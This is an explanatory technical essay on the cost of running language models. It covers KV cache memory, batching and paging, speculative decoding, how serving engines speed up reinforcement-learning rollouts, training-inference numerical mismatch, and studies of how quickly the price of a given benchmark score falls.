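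The fixed-size state makes it harder for a server to reuse work from one request in another. An ordinary cache only gets longer, so a server can reuse the beginning of it. The state overwrites itself and can't be run backwards, so LMSYS had to write software that saves copies at intervals and restarts from the nearest one. Reuse is very valuable in coding work, where Moonshot's Kimi announcement (2026) reports that more than 90% of the input is already in the cache. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for that input and $3.00 for input it has to process afresh.

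### What long reasoning needs

Memory limits how many answers a provider can generate at once. *Gossamer* (2026) explains that systems must reserve cache space for the full length of an answer, so the batch gets smaller as reasoning gets longer. The table shows how many requests of 131,072 tokens would fit if a group of chips had 500 GB left after loading the model. The K3 row counts the fixed state on all eight chips and the ordinary cache once.

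| Design | Cache per request | Requests in 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Example model, multi-head | 344 GB | 1 |
| Example model, grouped-query | 43 GB | 11 |
| Example model, multi-query | 5.4 GB | 93 |
| DeepSeek-V3, latent attention | 9.2 GB | 54 |
| Kimi K3, mixed layers | 4.0 GB | 125 |

A lab could still have built a reasoning model with ordinary attention. But the chips could have handled very few requests at once, so the provider would have lost most of the benefit of batching. The lab would have had the same problem when generating rollouts for training.

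The first reasoning models didn't need the newest designs. Grouped queries, a 2023 method developed for faster answers, were enough for solutions of about 15,500 tokens, the average for AIME 2024 problems in *R-KV* (2025). In the example model, the cache for a solution that long would take 41 GB with ordinary attention but a manageable 5 GB with grouped queries. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 uses grouped queries, and it solved most of the same problems.

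Agent work is more demanding. NVIDIA's Nemotron model, described in the previous section, used about 143,000 tokens per attempt at BrowseComp. If a single context held all of them, the cache would take 374 GB in the example model with ordinary attention, 47 GB with grouped queries, and about 10 GB at V3's cache size per token.

A smaller cache can also raise accuracy for a given budget. *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025) tested this on hard reasoning problems, measuring both the total cache a model read, which largely determines running time, and the most it held at once. For the same amount of either, models with compressed caches generally got more answers right because they could reason for longer or try more solutions. The best method used a little extra training to teach existing models which cache entries to drop. This is close to a direct test of whether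 a serving technique makes a model more capable, and the result is positive, at least per answer.

Dropping cache entries is riskier when the model has had no such training. *R-KV* found that an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model did as well as with its full cache when it kept 10% of the cache on AIME 2024 and 34% on an easier set of mathematics problems. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) tested the same kind of model with much smaller caches of 128 to 512 tokens. On the easier mathematics set, accuracy was 46% with the full cache. With 512 tokens, the best method scored 36% and R-KV scored 2%. On multiple-choice questions that need only common sense, the best method lost almost nothing. In *R-KV*, that kind of model needed at least 1,024 tokens to match the full cache in mathematics, so both results may be right. If so, a chain of reasoning needs a much smaller cache than its full text would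 fill, but performance collapses below some minimum size.

Developers' statements are consistent with the arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes ordinary attention as an obstacle to both deployment and effective post-training. DeepSeek used sparse attention throughout post-training and spent the equivalent of more than 10% of the pretraining cost on that stage. A variant called V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker penalty for long answers, matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Sparse attention made the long attempts cheaper, but the ability came from training on them, since the model was no better than its predecessor when both had the same post-training. Measuring how much sparse attention contributed would take a second run with full attention and the same budget.

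Moonshot trained K3 by reinforcement learning on agent tasks of up to a million tokens, and LMSYS credits the mixed layers with making a context of that length affordable. But K3's BrowseComp results suggest that a context that long isn't always necessary. The model scored 90.4 with the full million tokens available and 91.2 when the software condensed the context each time it reached 300,000 tokens. A lab with larger caches could also condense the context, but 300,000 tokens would still take 786 GB in the example model with ordinary attention.

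## Does faster serving software speed up reinforcement learning?

Smaller caches leave memory for more answers on each chip, but this only helps if the serving software keeps that memory full. Engineers wrote this software to make answers cheaper for customers. Labs now also use it in reinforcement learning, where generating rollouts usually takes more time than everything else combined, so an improvement made for customers has a good chance of speeding up training too.

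### Keeping the chip full

Users send requests at different times and need answers of different lengths, which makes it hard to keep a batch full. Suppose four requests in a batch need 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. If the software keeps the batch together until the longest answer ends, it runs 1,000 steps with four places each, and only 1,600 of those 4,000 places produce a useful token.

Orca, a serving system from 2022, introduced a way round this that engineers now call continuous batching. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, describe how it works:

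1. The engine computes one token for every request in the batch.
2. It removes the requests that have finished.
3. It fills the free places with waiting requests and starts again.

A new request then waits for one step instead of a whole batch.

The next limit was memory. Engines stored each request's KV cache in one continuous block, and because they couldn't predict an answer's length, they reserved enough space for the longest answer allowed. Kwon and colleagues, most of them at Berkeley, found that only 20% to 38% of the cache memory in such systems held actual tokens. To lower the cost per request, they borrowed a solution from operating systems, which divide a computer's memory into small pages and allocate them as programs need them. Their engine, vLLM, divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and records their locations in a table, so a request's blocks can be anywhere in memory.

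One of the paper's test models has 13 billion parameters and needs 800 KB of cache per token. On a chip with 40 GB of memory, about 12 GB is left for caches. If every request reserves space for 2,048 tokens, or 1.6 GB, seven requests fit. If memory is instead allocated in blocks of 16 tokens, a request that uses 300 tokens needs 19 blocks and wastes only four token slots, so about 50 such requests fit.

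Kwon and colleagues tested vLLM on requests modelled on real ChatGPT conversations. At similar delays, it handled 2.7 to 8 times as many requests per second as a version of Orca that reserved memory for the maximum length, and 1.7 to 2.7 times as many as an idealised version that was given the length of every answer in advance. The researchers built both versions of Orca themselves because the original was not public. Looking up memory blocks made vLLM's attention step 20–26% slower, but it still handled more requests overall because it ran larger batches.

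Paging does little for pretraining. Kwon and colleagues note that training usually uses fixed-size data, so engineers can plan memory use in advance. Paging helps with rollouts because their lengths are unpredictable, like those of customers' answers. Rollouts also benefit from another vLLM feature, which stores a prompt's cache once when the model writes several answers to it. This saved 6% to 31% of the cache memory in the tests, and it suits reinforcement learning, which typically generates 8 to 16 attempts at each task.

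### Drafting and checking

Speculative decoding gets more than one token out of each pass through the model. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, developed it at Google to make large models answer faster without retraining them. It relies on the fact that many tokens are easy to guess:

1. A small draft model writes g tokens, one after another.
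2. The large model processes all of them in a single pass, as it would a short prompt, and computes its own probabilities at each position.
3. Going from left to right, the program keeps a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p is the large model's probability and q the draft model's.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p − q). If it keeps the whole draft, it adds one more token from the large model.

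Suppose the draft model gives "cup" a 60% chance and "glass" 40%, while the large model gives them 80% and 20%. The program always keeps "cup". It keeps "glass" half the time and otherwise replaces it with "cup". "Cup" therefore appears 60% + 20% = 80% of the time, exactly as often as with the large model alone. This holds for any draft model, so a bad one wastes time without changing the distribution of the text.

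In this example the program accepts 80% of drafted tokens. If a is the acceptance rate and is the same at every position, one check produces on average

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and g = 4, that is (1 − 0.328) / 0.2, or about 3.4. The draft model takes time too. If each of its runs takes 5% as long as a run of the large model, which is the most that Leviathan and colleagues saw, the speedup falls from 3.4 to 2.8. On an 11-billion-parameter model they measured speedups of two to three times.

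The large model processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens, so checking takes about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as ordinary decoding. The extra arithmetic adds no time when memory speed is the limit, because the processor would otherwise be idle, but it does add time in a large batch. The 70-billion-parameter model in the first section could serve about 300 users before arithmetic became the limit, but only about 60 if it checks five positions for each user. With 300 users, a check takes 106 milliseconds, whereas ordinary decoding produces the same 3.4 tokens in 71.

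The same happens in practice. LMSYS reports that, for Kimi K3, the team behind the serving engine SGLang trained a draft model that raised the speed for a single user from about 113 to 423 tokens per second. On chat requests, a typical check of eight positions produced only 2.7 tokens. When the engine is busy, it now shortens drafts and checks only tokens that are likely enough to be accepted. With 256 requests in a batch, this raised output by 68% compared with checking every drafted token.

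Many models now draft their own tokens using multi-token prediction, in which developers add small output heads that learn to predict tokens further ahead. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 method for faster decoding, but also cites a 2024 study in which the extra heads made large models better, especially at code. DeepSeek-V3 then brought the technique to frontier-scale pretraining, and Qwen, GLM, Kimi and NVIDIA's models followed. Because the technique can improve training as well as speed up decoding, a lab without customers could have adopted it for the training benefit alone. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes how the heads draft tokens in a chain. Each head starts from the internal state of the one before, and the main model checks the result in one pass. The models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reuse one head for the whole chain, but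 errors build up and the main model accepts fewer of the later tokens.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, break training into a loop:

1. The system picks a batch of tasks.
2. The current model writes a group of rollouts for each task.
3. A grader scores them.
4. The system compares each score with the rest of its group.
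5. The trainer runs the attempts through the model and adjusts the parameters.
6. The system copies the new parameters to the machines that write rollouts, and the loop starts again.

A common rule for the comparison in step 4 is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where r_i is the score of attempt i. If two of eight attempts are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right attempts get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every value is zero, and the system has paid for eight rollouts that teach the model nothing.

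Step 2 is inference, and it usually runs on the same engines that serve customers. By the rules of thumb in the first section, generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so rollouts account for about a quarter of the total arithmetic. But they take far more than a quarter of the time, which *SortedRL* (2026) attributes mainly to memory speed, the usual limit on decoding.

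Some of the best figures come from two papers. Qin, He and colleagues at Moonshot and Tsinghua University timed production workloads for *Seer* (2025). Iso, Mitra and colleagues at NVIDIA trained two 8-billion-parameter models for *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026). The table adds measurements from *RollPacker* (2025), *History Rhymes* (2025) and the survey by Gholipour and colleagues.

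| Workload | Time spent on rollouts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | *History Rhymes* |
| Kimi K2 | 87% | Qin and colleagues |
| Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% | *History Rhymes* |
| Qwen3-8B, already able to reason | 72% | Iso and colleagues |
| Tasks that another model grades | 71% | *RollPacker* |
| Qwen3-8B, from the base model | 66% | Iso and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 63% | Qin and colleagues |
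| Production requests, long reasoning | 58% | Gholipour and colleagues |
| Production requests, shorter answers | 49% | Gholipour and colleagues |

The share grows with the length of the answers. In *History Rhymes* it passed 95% once the limit reached 32,000 tokens.

If rollouts take a share r of the time and become s times faster, the whole step becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (r/s + 1 − r)

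If rollouts take 80% of a run's time and become twice as fast, the whole run speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 1.67. The factor would be 1.77 if rollouts took 87% of the time, as with Kimi K2, and only 1.32 if they took 49%. If the other stages take 20% of the time, even instant rollouts couldn't speed up the run by more than a factor of 5.

The efficiency multiplier k is 1.67 for reinforcement learning alone. If a lab spends a tenth as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, it can either save about 4% of the combined budget or do 1.67 times as much reinforcement learning for the same money. Doing more reinforcement learning is probably worth more, since reasoning ability comes largely from it.

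### Serving engines inside the trainer

Reinforcement-learning systems mostly combine two existing programs. Seer uses vLLM to generate rollouts and Megatron, a program for training very large models, to update the parameters. It also moves caches between machines with a system adapted from Mooncake, which Moonshot developed to serve its Kimi chatbot. NVIDIA also used vLLM to generate rollouts for one of its models, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

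The open-source system slime joins Megatron to SGLang, and its developers list every GLM model from 4.5 to 5.2 as trained with it. LMSYS's *slime* (2025) explains that the system uses SGLang because reinforcement learning generates so much text during training that inference speed becomes crucial. Users can pass any SGLang setting through slime, so they can usually use new serving optimisations in training without further work. RadixArk built another system, Miles, on top of slime, and the vLLM project maintains a version that uses vLLM instead of SGLang. On the day Moonshot released K3, SGLang could already serve it and Miles could train it. In a 12-hour demonstration, Miles raised K3's score on AIME 2024 from 43.3% to 76.7% by adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

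Reinforcement learning has also led to improvements in serving software. A trainer changes the model at every step, which a customer-facing engine rarely has to do, so the slime developers helped speed up parameter updates in SGLang. They also worked on a command that stops unfinished answers and returns the text so far, which lets a trainer move on once it has enough rollouts.

It is harder to tell how common this is at the leading closed labs. SGLang's *post training integration* page says more than ten top companies and frontier labs in the US and China use the software for post-training, but doesn't name any of them.

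None of these sources compares reinforcement learning with and without continuous batching or paging, because both were standard by the time labs trained reasoning models. Kwon and colleagues put vLLM's speedup over earlier engines at two to four times. As a rough estimate, if rollouts now take 80% of a training step and would take two to four times as long on an older engine, the whole step would take 1.8 to 3.4 times as long. The real figure could differ, because customers' requests arrive over time while a trainer has the whole batch from the start. The gain is still substantial, and it came from software that engineers wrote for serving.

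### Measured gains in training

Speculative decoding arrived late enough to be compared directly with ordinary decoding. Iso and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B from its base model on mathematics problems, once with ordinary decoding and once with a draft model that proposed three tokens at a time. The table gives the average seconds per step.

| Stage | Ordinary decoding | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
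| Writing rollouts | 100.0 | 56.6 |
| Recomputing probabilities | 17.8 | 18.1 |
| Updating the model | 31.3 | 30.5 |
| Other | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Total | 151.2 | 107.5 |

Rollouts became 1.8 times faster and the whole training step 1.41 times faster, while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose as it did without the technique. This is close to an ideal test of whether a serving technique makes training cheaper. For a model that could already reason, the whole step became 1.35 times faster.

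A poor choice of draft length or drafting method can erase the gains. For the reasoning model, drafts of five or seven tokens were slower than no drafts, although the model accepted more tokens per check. A simpler method that drafts by looking up repeated phrases slowed the rollouts for both models. A draft model trained on general chat sped up the base model's rollouts by a factor of 1.51, compared with 1.77 for one trained on answers to the same mathematics problems. Iso and colleagues also project a 2.5-fold speedup of the whole run for a 235-billion-parameter model, but that figure comes from a simulation with very favourable settings.

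Reports on large models describe gains of similar size. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that multi-token prediction made rollouts up to 1.46 times faster. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports rollouts about twice as fast and training 1.7 times faster overall, which fits the formula if rollouts took about 82% of training time before the speedup. Its developers kept training the draft model alongside the main one, so the acceptance rate rose during the run instead of falling as the main model changed.

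NVIDIA saw the largest benefit on the slowest rollouts. Rollouts in Seer's workloads range from a few hundred tokens to 96,000, and in the usual setup no update can start until the last one ends. Continuous batching can't keep every chip busy once there are no tasks left to add. In one step that *History Rhymes* measured, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. Late in the phase, the chips still working have small batches, which leaves them spare computing capacity to check drafts. *BubbleSpec* (2026) also uses the idle chips to write drafts for the next steps.

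Seer uses better scheduling to reduce the long wait. Attempts at the same task tend to have similar lengths, so Seer runs one attempt early to estimate the length of the others and starts the longest groups first. It also cuts rollouts into chunks that it can move to less busy machines. Attempts at the same task also share many phrases, which Seer reuses as drafts. Together, these changes raised rollout output by 44% to 104% over an already well-tuned system.

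Some of the largest gains come from methods that are of no use for serving customers. Asynchronous training lets the model keep writing rollouts while the trainer updates it. The survey lists a system that made a training step 10.7 times faster this way for a model with 405 billion parameters. Another method skips tasks that are likely to be too easy or too hard, and needs 3.35 times fewer rollouts. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because each study has a different baseline, and only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey report both faster execution and better learning per rollout. They still show that serving engines are only a starting point, and that the labs' own need for faster training now drives much of the work.

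### When two programs disagree

A drawback of using one program to write rollouts and another to learn from them is that the two give slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Serving engines and trainers add numbers in different orders because each is built to do a different job quickly.

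*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model. The serving engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer, using the same parameters, assigned a higher probability to a colon and a line break. The probabilities differ far less for most tokens, but the training method assumes that the rollouts come from the exact model it is updating.

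To measure the effect, the researchers wrote a rollout engine called VeXact that reproduces the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model twice, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its score on AIME 2024 fell from 29.3% to 6.7%. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 53.4%. Rounding differences alone therefore caused the decline, although the researchers had deliberately left out the usual safeguards.

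One remedy is to remove the differences at the source. VeXact uses the trainer's model code and adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which makes it somewhat slower. For mixture-of-experts models, engineers can record which experts each token used in the rollout and make the trainer use the same ones. Speculative decoding preserves the model's probabilities, so in principle it needs no such correction. Rollouts in 4-bit precision widen the gap between the rollout and the trainer unless training simulates the rounding.

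The alternative is to correct the update. If the trainer gives a token probability p and the serving engine gave it q, the trainer multiplies that token's contribution by p/q. A token at 40% in the trainer and 50% in the engine counts 0.8 times as much, because the engine generates it too often. Engineers cap the ratio, for example at 2, to keep rare tokens from dominating the update. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this token-by-token ratio doesn't correct for the text before the token, which the engine also generated with slightly wrong probabilities.

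Asynchronous training makes the mismatch worse, because the engine generates text with old parameters. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) tests the two problems separately by training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. In one setup the engine used 8-bit numbers, and in the other it kept the model's original parameters for all 40 steps. The paper also tests score centring, which subtracts the mismatch's average push on the parameters at each token. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved after training. The model solved 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training without either problem.

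| Correction | 8-bit engine | Old parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Capped p/q ratio | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Rounding errors stay about the same size throughout training, so centring handles them well. Errors from old parameters grow with every update and distort the next update, and no correction in the table fully compensates for them. Li and colleagues recommend sending fresh parameters to the engine once the ratios become too uneven. These were short runs on a tiny model, but they suggest that faster serving methods carry over to training if the numerical errors stay small and engineers correct for them.

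### OpenAI's cheaper answers

Product pressure still leads to savings, but outsiders can't trace their effect on training. In June 2026 The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the discussions, that OpenAI engineers had found a way to cut the cost of inference by more than half. They used it to serve ChatGPT visitors without an account, and at one point needed only a couple of hundred NVIDIA chips to serve them all. These visitors probably account for little of ChatGPT's use, and the article doesn't give the number of chips needed before the change.

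The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* says it is unclear whether the full product would save as much, and lists better models as one of several possible uses for the freed chips. Neither article mentions an effect on training, and the method is unknown. If OpenAI found a faster way to decode, it could also use that method for rollouts. If it sent easy questions to a smaller model, one possibility The Information raises, training would not benefit directly, because rollouts have to come from the model being trained.

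## How fast is a given level of performance getting cheaper, and where does the saving go?

Labs keep their serving costs secret but publish their prices, so outsiders can track the price at fixed performance, which is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score. Estimates of how fast this price falls range from about 3-fold to 900-fold a year. They differ mostly in what they count as the price and in how recently a model first reached the score.

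### Pricing tokens or pricing answers

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published the best-known estimate in March 2025. On six benchmarks, they took the scores of well-known models, recorded each new low in the price of matching them, and fitted a constant yearly rate of decline. The rates ranged from a 9-fold to a 900-fold fall in price per year. The table shows the record prices for matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

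| Model | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

The fitted decline is 40-fold a year, but the price fell unevenly. It dropped by a factor of 46 in under eleven weeks in early 2024 and then hardly moved for seven months. The figure of 900 is based on even less evidence, from four models that matched GPT-4o's score on the same test over seven months. In that time the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 60-fold. Extending the fitted line to a full year gives about 900, but no price in the data fell that far within a year. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest drops were recent and might not last.

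Prices per token are also misleading when models write answers of very different lengths. If a new reasoning model costs half as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens, each answer costs five times as much. Epoch AI has since conceded that, for this reason, its 2025 figures aren't ideal evidence, and that they are probably unusually vulnerable to distortion by models tuned to the benchmarks.

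*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) measures the cost of a correct answer instead. It divides the cost of an attempt by the probability of success, so if a 5-cent attempt succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs 20 cents. This cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only by a factor of 3.2 a year on the harder AIME 2024.

*The Price of Progress*, by a team at MIT, prices a whole benchmark run. The team multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, which they recovered from pages saved by the Internet Archive between April 2024 and November 2025. For GPQA-Diamond this gave them 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted

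log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is the date and logit(Y) = ln(Y / (1 − Y)), which stretches out the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. For their main results, they dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a careful buyer wouldn't choose it.

The price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, 11.7 on a mock version of AIME and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, running from 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA-Diamond and from 5.3 to 25.9 for AIME. For SWE-bench, which has only 13 data points, the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all.

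The most recent large study, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. It finds that the cost of a given level of performance fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye's summary of the study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), gives rates of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026), by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, reports that the cost per task at a given level of ability fell even faster, by about 30-fold in a year.

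| Study | Period | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Three years to early 2025 | Tokens | 9 to 900 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | April 2024 to November 2025 | A benchmark run | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | A benchmark question | 13 times |
| CatalystNeuro | Year to August 2026 | A task | About 30 times |

Estimates that count the tokens an answer uses are much closer together than the range of 9 to 900 suggests. A fair summary is that a given level of performance gets about ten times cheaper each year, though the true rate could be much higher or lower.

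### Fast at first, then slower

The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, which explains much of the remaining disagreement over the yearly rate. Roodman and Bye report that the price initially falls by 66% a quarter, equivalent to a 75-fold drop over a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate declines evenly in between, the price falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second.

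One of the study's examples shows the early phase. An o3 model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a drop of about 725-fold. The cost therefore fell at least 80-fold a year, six times the study's average rate.

*The Price of Progress* found the same pattern when it grouped models by GPQA-Diamond score. The price fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest-scoring group and by a factor of 1.7 in the lowest. A study that focuses on recent performance milestones will therefore report a faster fall than one that follows older milestones, even if both measure correctly.

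Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a given level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from a shrinking profit margin rather than better technique.

### Separating algorithms from hardware and margins

The MIT team tried to remove the margins by looking at open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to such a model, so competition should push its price close to the cost of running it. They treat the fall in price as a product of three factors:

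fall in price = algorithms × hardware × margins

The fall in price for open-weight models excludes changes in profit margins. Dividing that fall by the improvement in hardware gives the saving from better algorithms. The table applies this calculation to the figures in *The Price of Progress*.

| Yearly factor | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
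| Margins (all ÷ open-weight) | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms (open-weight ÷ hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The estimated factor for algorithms is about 3 on both benchmarks, but the close agreement is partly luck, since the 90% intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA-Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME. The margin factor is even less certain. On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap almost completely, so competition may have contributed nothing there.

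The hardware factor is a smaller concern. The team assumes that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, which gives a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. But according to the title of the source they cite, performance per dollar *improves* by about 30%, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic factor on GPQA-Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5.

The choice of models matters far more. When the team included every open-weight model, the price fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 2.7 on AIME. Adjusting for hardware lowers these to 0.85 and 1.9, so on GPQA-Diamond the algorithms seem to have got slightly worse. The team attributes this to many developers aiming for speed or for abilities these benchmarks don't measure. That is plausible, and buyers care about the best deals anyway. But dropping the later models that were poor value also makes the trend steeper,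 so the factor of 3 describes only the best open models.

The method doesn't strictly require prices to be near cost, because a constant margin would leave the trend unchanged, but a changing margin would distort it. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an earlier analysis by the same researchers (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues), discusses this problem. Prices for the same open model vary a lot between providers, and the developer often charges more than outside hosts do. Hosts also trade off price against speed. Using the lowest price reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

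Growth in traffic could also distort the result, because fuller batches make tokens cheaper with no change in technique. If hosts of open models gained customers over the period, some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from higher traffic. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that large providers have economies of scale, but believe this mostly doesn't affect the results.

*The Price of Progress* also compares its factor of 3 with an experimental study of energy use, which found a gain of 3.1 after controlling for hardware. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so it is a factor of about 1.8 a year if the period is two years. That rate is closer to the slow fall at the bottom of the GPQA-Diamond range than to the headline figure.

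The team counts everything except hardware and margin as algorithms, including better training data, distillation, mixture-of-experts, quantization and serving software. The earlier analysis compared the prices of old and new models at nearly the same date, in mid-2025, so hosts ran them all on current hardware. This should also remove most gains from serving software, because a host can run an old model on new software. Even so, at a given score on MMLU-Pro, newer open-weight models were cheaper by a factor of 3 to 4 per year of release date in a regression, and by about 12 when the researchers grouped models by score and took the cheapest. The tests and methods differ from those in the later paper, so this is only a hint that most of the fall in price comes from better models rather than better serving software.

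Gundlach and colleagues also split the price into the number of active parameters a model needs for a given score and the cost of running each parameter. Distillation, mixture-of-experts and longer training of small models reduce the number of active parameters needed. Speculative decoding and grouped-query attention make each parameter cheaper to run. Among the strongest models, the cost per parameter had fallen relatively little, which again suggests that the saving came mainly from smaller models. *Cost-of-Pass* also attributes most of the progress to new models. Small models did most to lower the cost of basic arithmetic, large models the cost of knowledge questions, and reasoning models the cost of hard mathematics.

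### Do small models owe their progress to large ones?

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thinks distillation explains most of the threefold yearly fall in cost. Labs keep building better large models and training small ones on their outputs, so each generation of small models reaches scores that used to require a larger, more expensive model.

One critic replied that distillation gives a one-time gain. Small models become much better for their size when a lab first uses it, but after that the gap between small and large models should stay about the same. If Gemini 3 Flash improves on Gemini 2.5 Flash by as much as Gemini 3 Pro improves on Gemini 2.5 Pro, distillation added no new gain between those generations, unless the method itself got better.

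Byrnes answered by imagining two models of the same size, such as 50 billion parameters, one distilled from an older flagship and the other from a newer one. He expects the model distilled from the newer flagship to be better. The critic accepted that this could happen, but argued that the improvement would then come from whatever made the newer flagship better, such as data.

The two positions are compatible. Suppose a large model's ability at time t is B(t), and distillation produces a small model with ability B(t) − g, where g is the gap between them. An old score becomes cheap to reach when B(t) − g passes it. Shrinking g brings that date forward once, but the pace afterwards depends on how fast B(t) rises, because distillation passes on progress made in the large models.

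The evidence from DeepSeek's models is mixed. The small V4 base model improved through better training alone, but the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model gained far more from training on R1's answers than from its own reinforcement learning. To the extent that Byrnes is right, falling prices result from progress at the frontier and can cause it only by freeing money and computing.

### Subsidies and flattering benchmarks

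AI companies have lost a lot of money, so prices could be falling because investors pay part of the bill. Nils Lehr raised this objection in reply to Roodman and Bye and expected the price curve to be much flatter once losses are included.

A subsidy affects the level of prices more easily than their trend. If a company always charges half of what an answer costs, its prices fall exactly as fast as its costs. If its costs fell threefold a year and its prices 13-fold, a company that started out charging cost would be charging 23% of cost after one year, 5% after two and 1% after three. Subsidies could therefore explain a sudden drop in one company's prices, but they are unlikely to explain a steep trend over several years. The open-weight figures support this, because outside hosts' prices fell almost fivefold a year even though those hosts have less reason to sell at a loss.

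Benchmarks are a more serious problem, because heavily distilled models score higher on them than their general ability warrants, which may exaggerate the fall in price. Epoch AI accepts this, and also expects that models below some minimum size cannot have strong general ability as agents, however much distillation is used. A cheaper model that matches GPT-4's score may therefore be less useful than GPT-4 was.

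Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that the cost of finished work includes failed attempts, the software around the model, and the person who checks the result, as well as tokens. If a task takes $1 of tokens and $5 of checking, a 13-fold fall in token costs lowers the total from $6 to $5.08, or 15%. If the cheaper model is less reliable, checking may take long enough to cancel even that saving. Nobody in this debate has measured the price of finished work over time, so the figure of a tenfold fall per year applies only to benchmark answers.

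### The best answers are getting more expensive

Running the best model has become more expensive, even as earlier levels of performance have become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the best-performing model on a benchmark rises 3 to 18 times each year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, but the most expensive runs leave little doubt that the cost is rising. For example, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

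The best result can get more expensive even as a given level of performance gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small gain in accuracy takes a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much as before. In his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI describes how reasoning models do better the more one spends on them, while any level of performance they reach soon gets cheaper.

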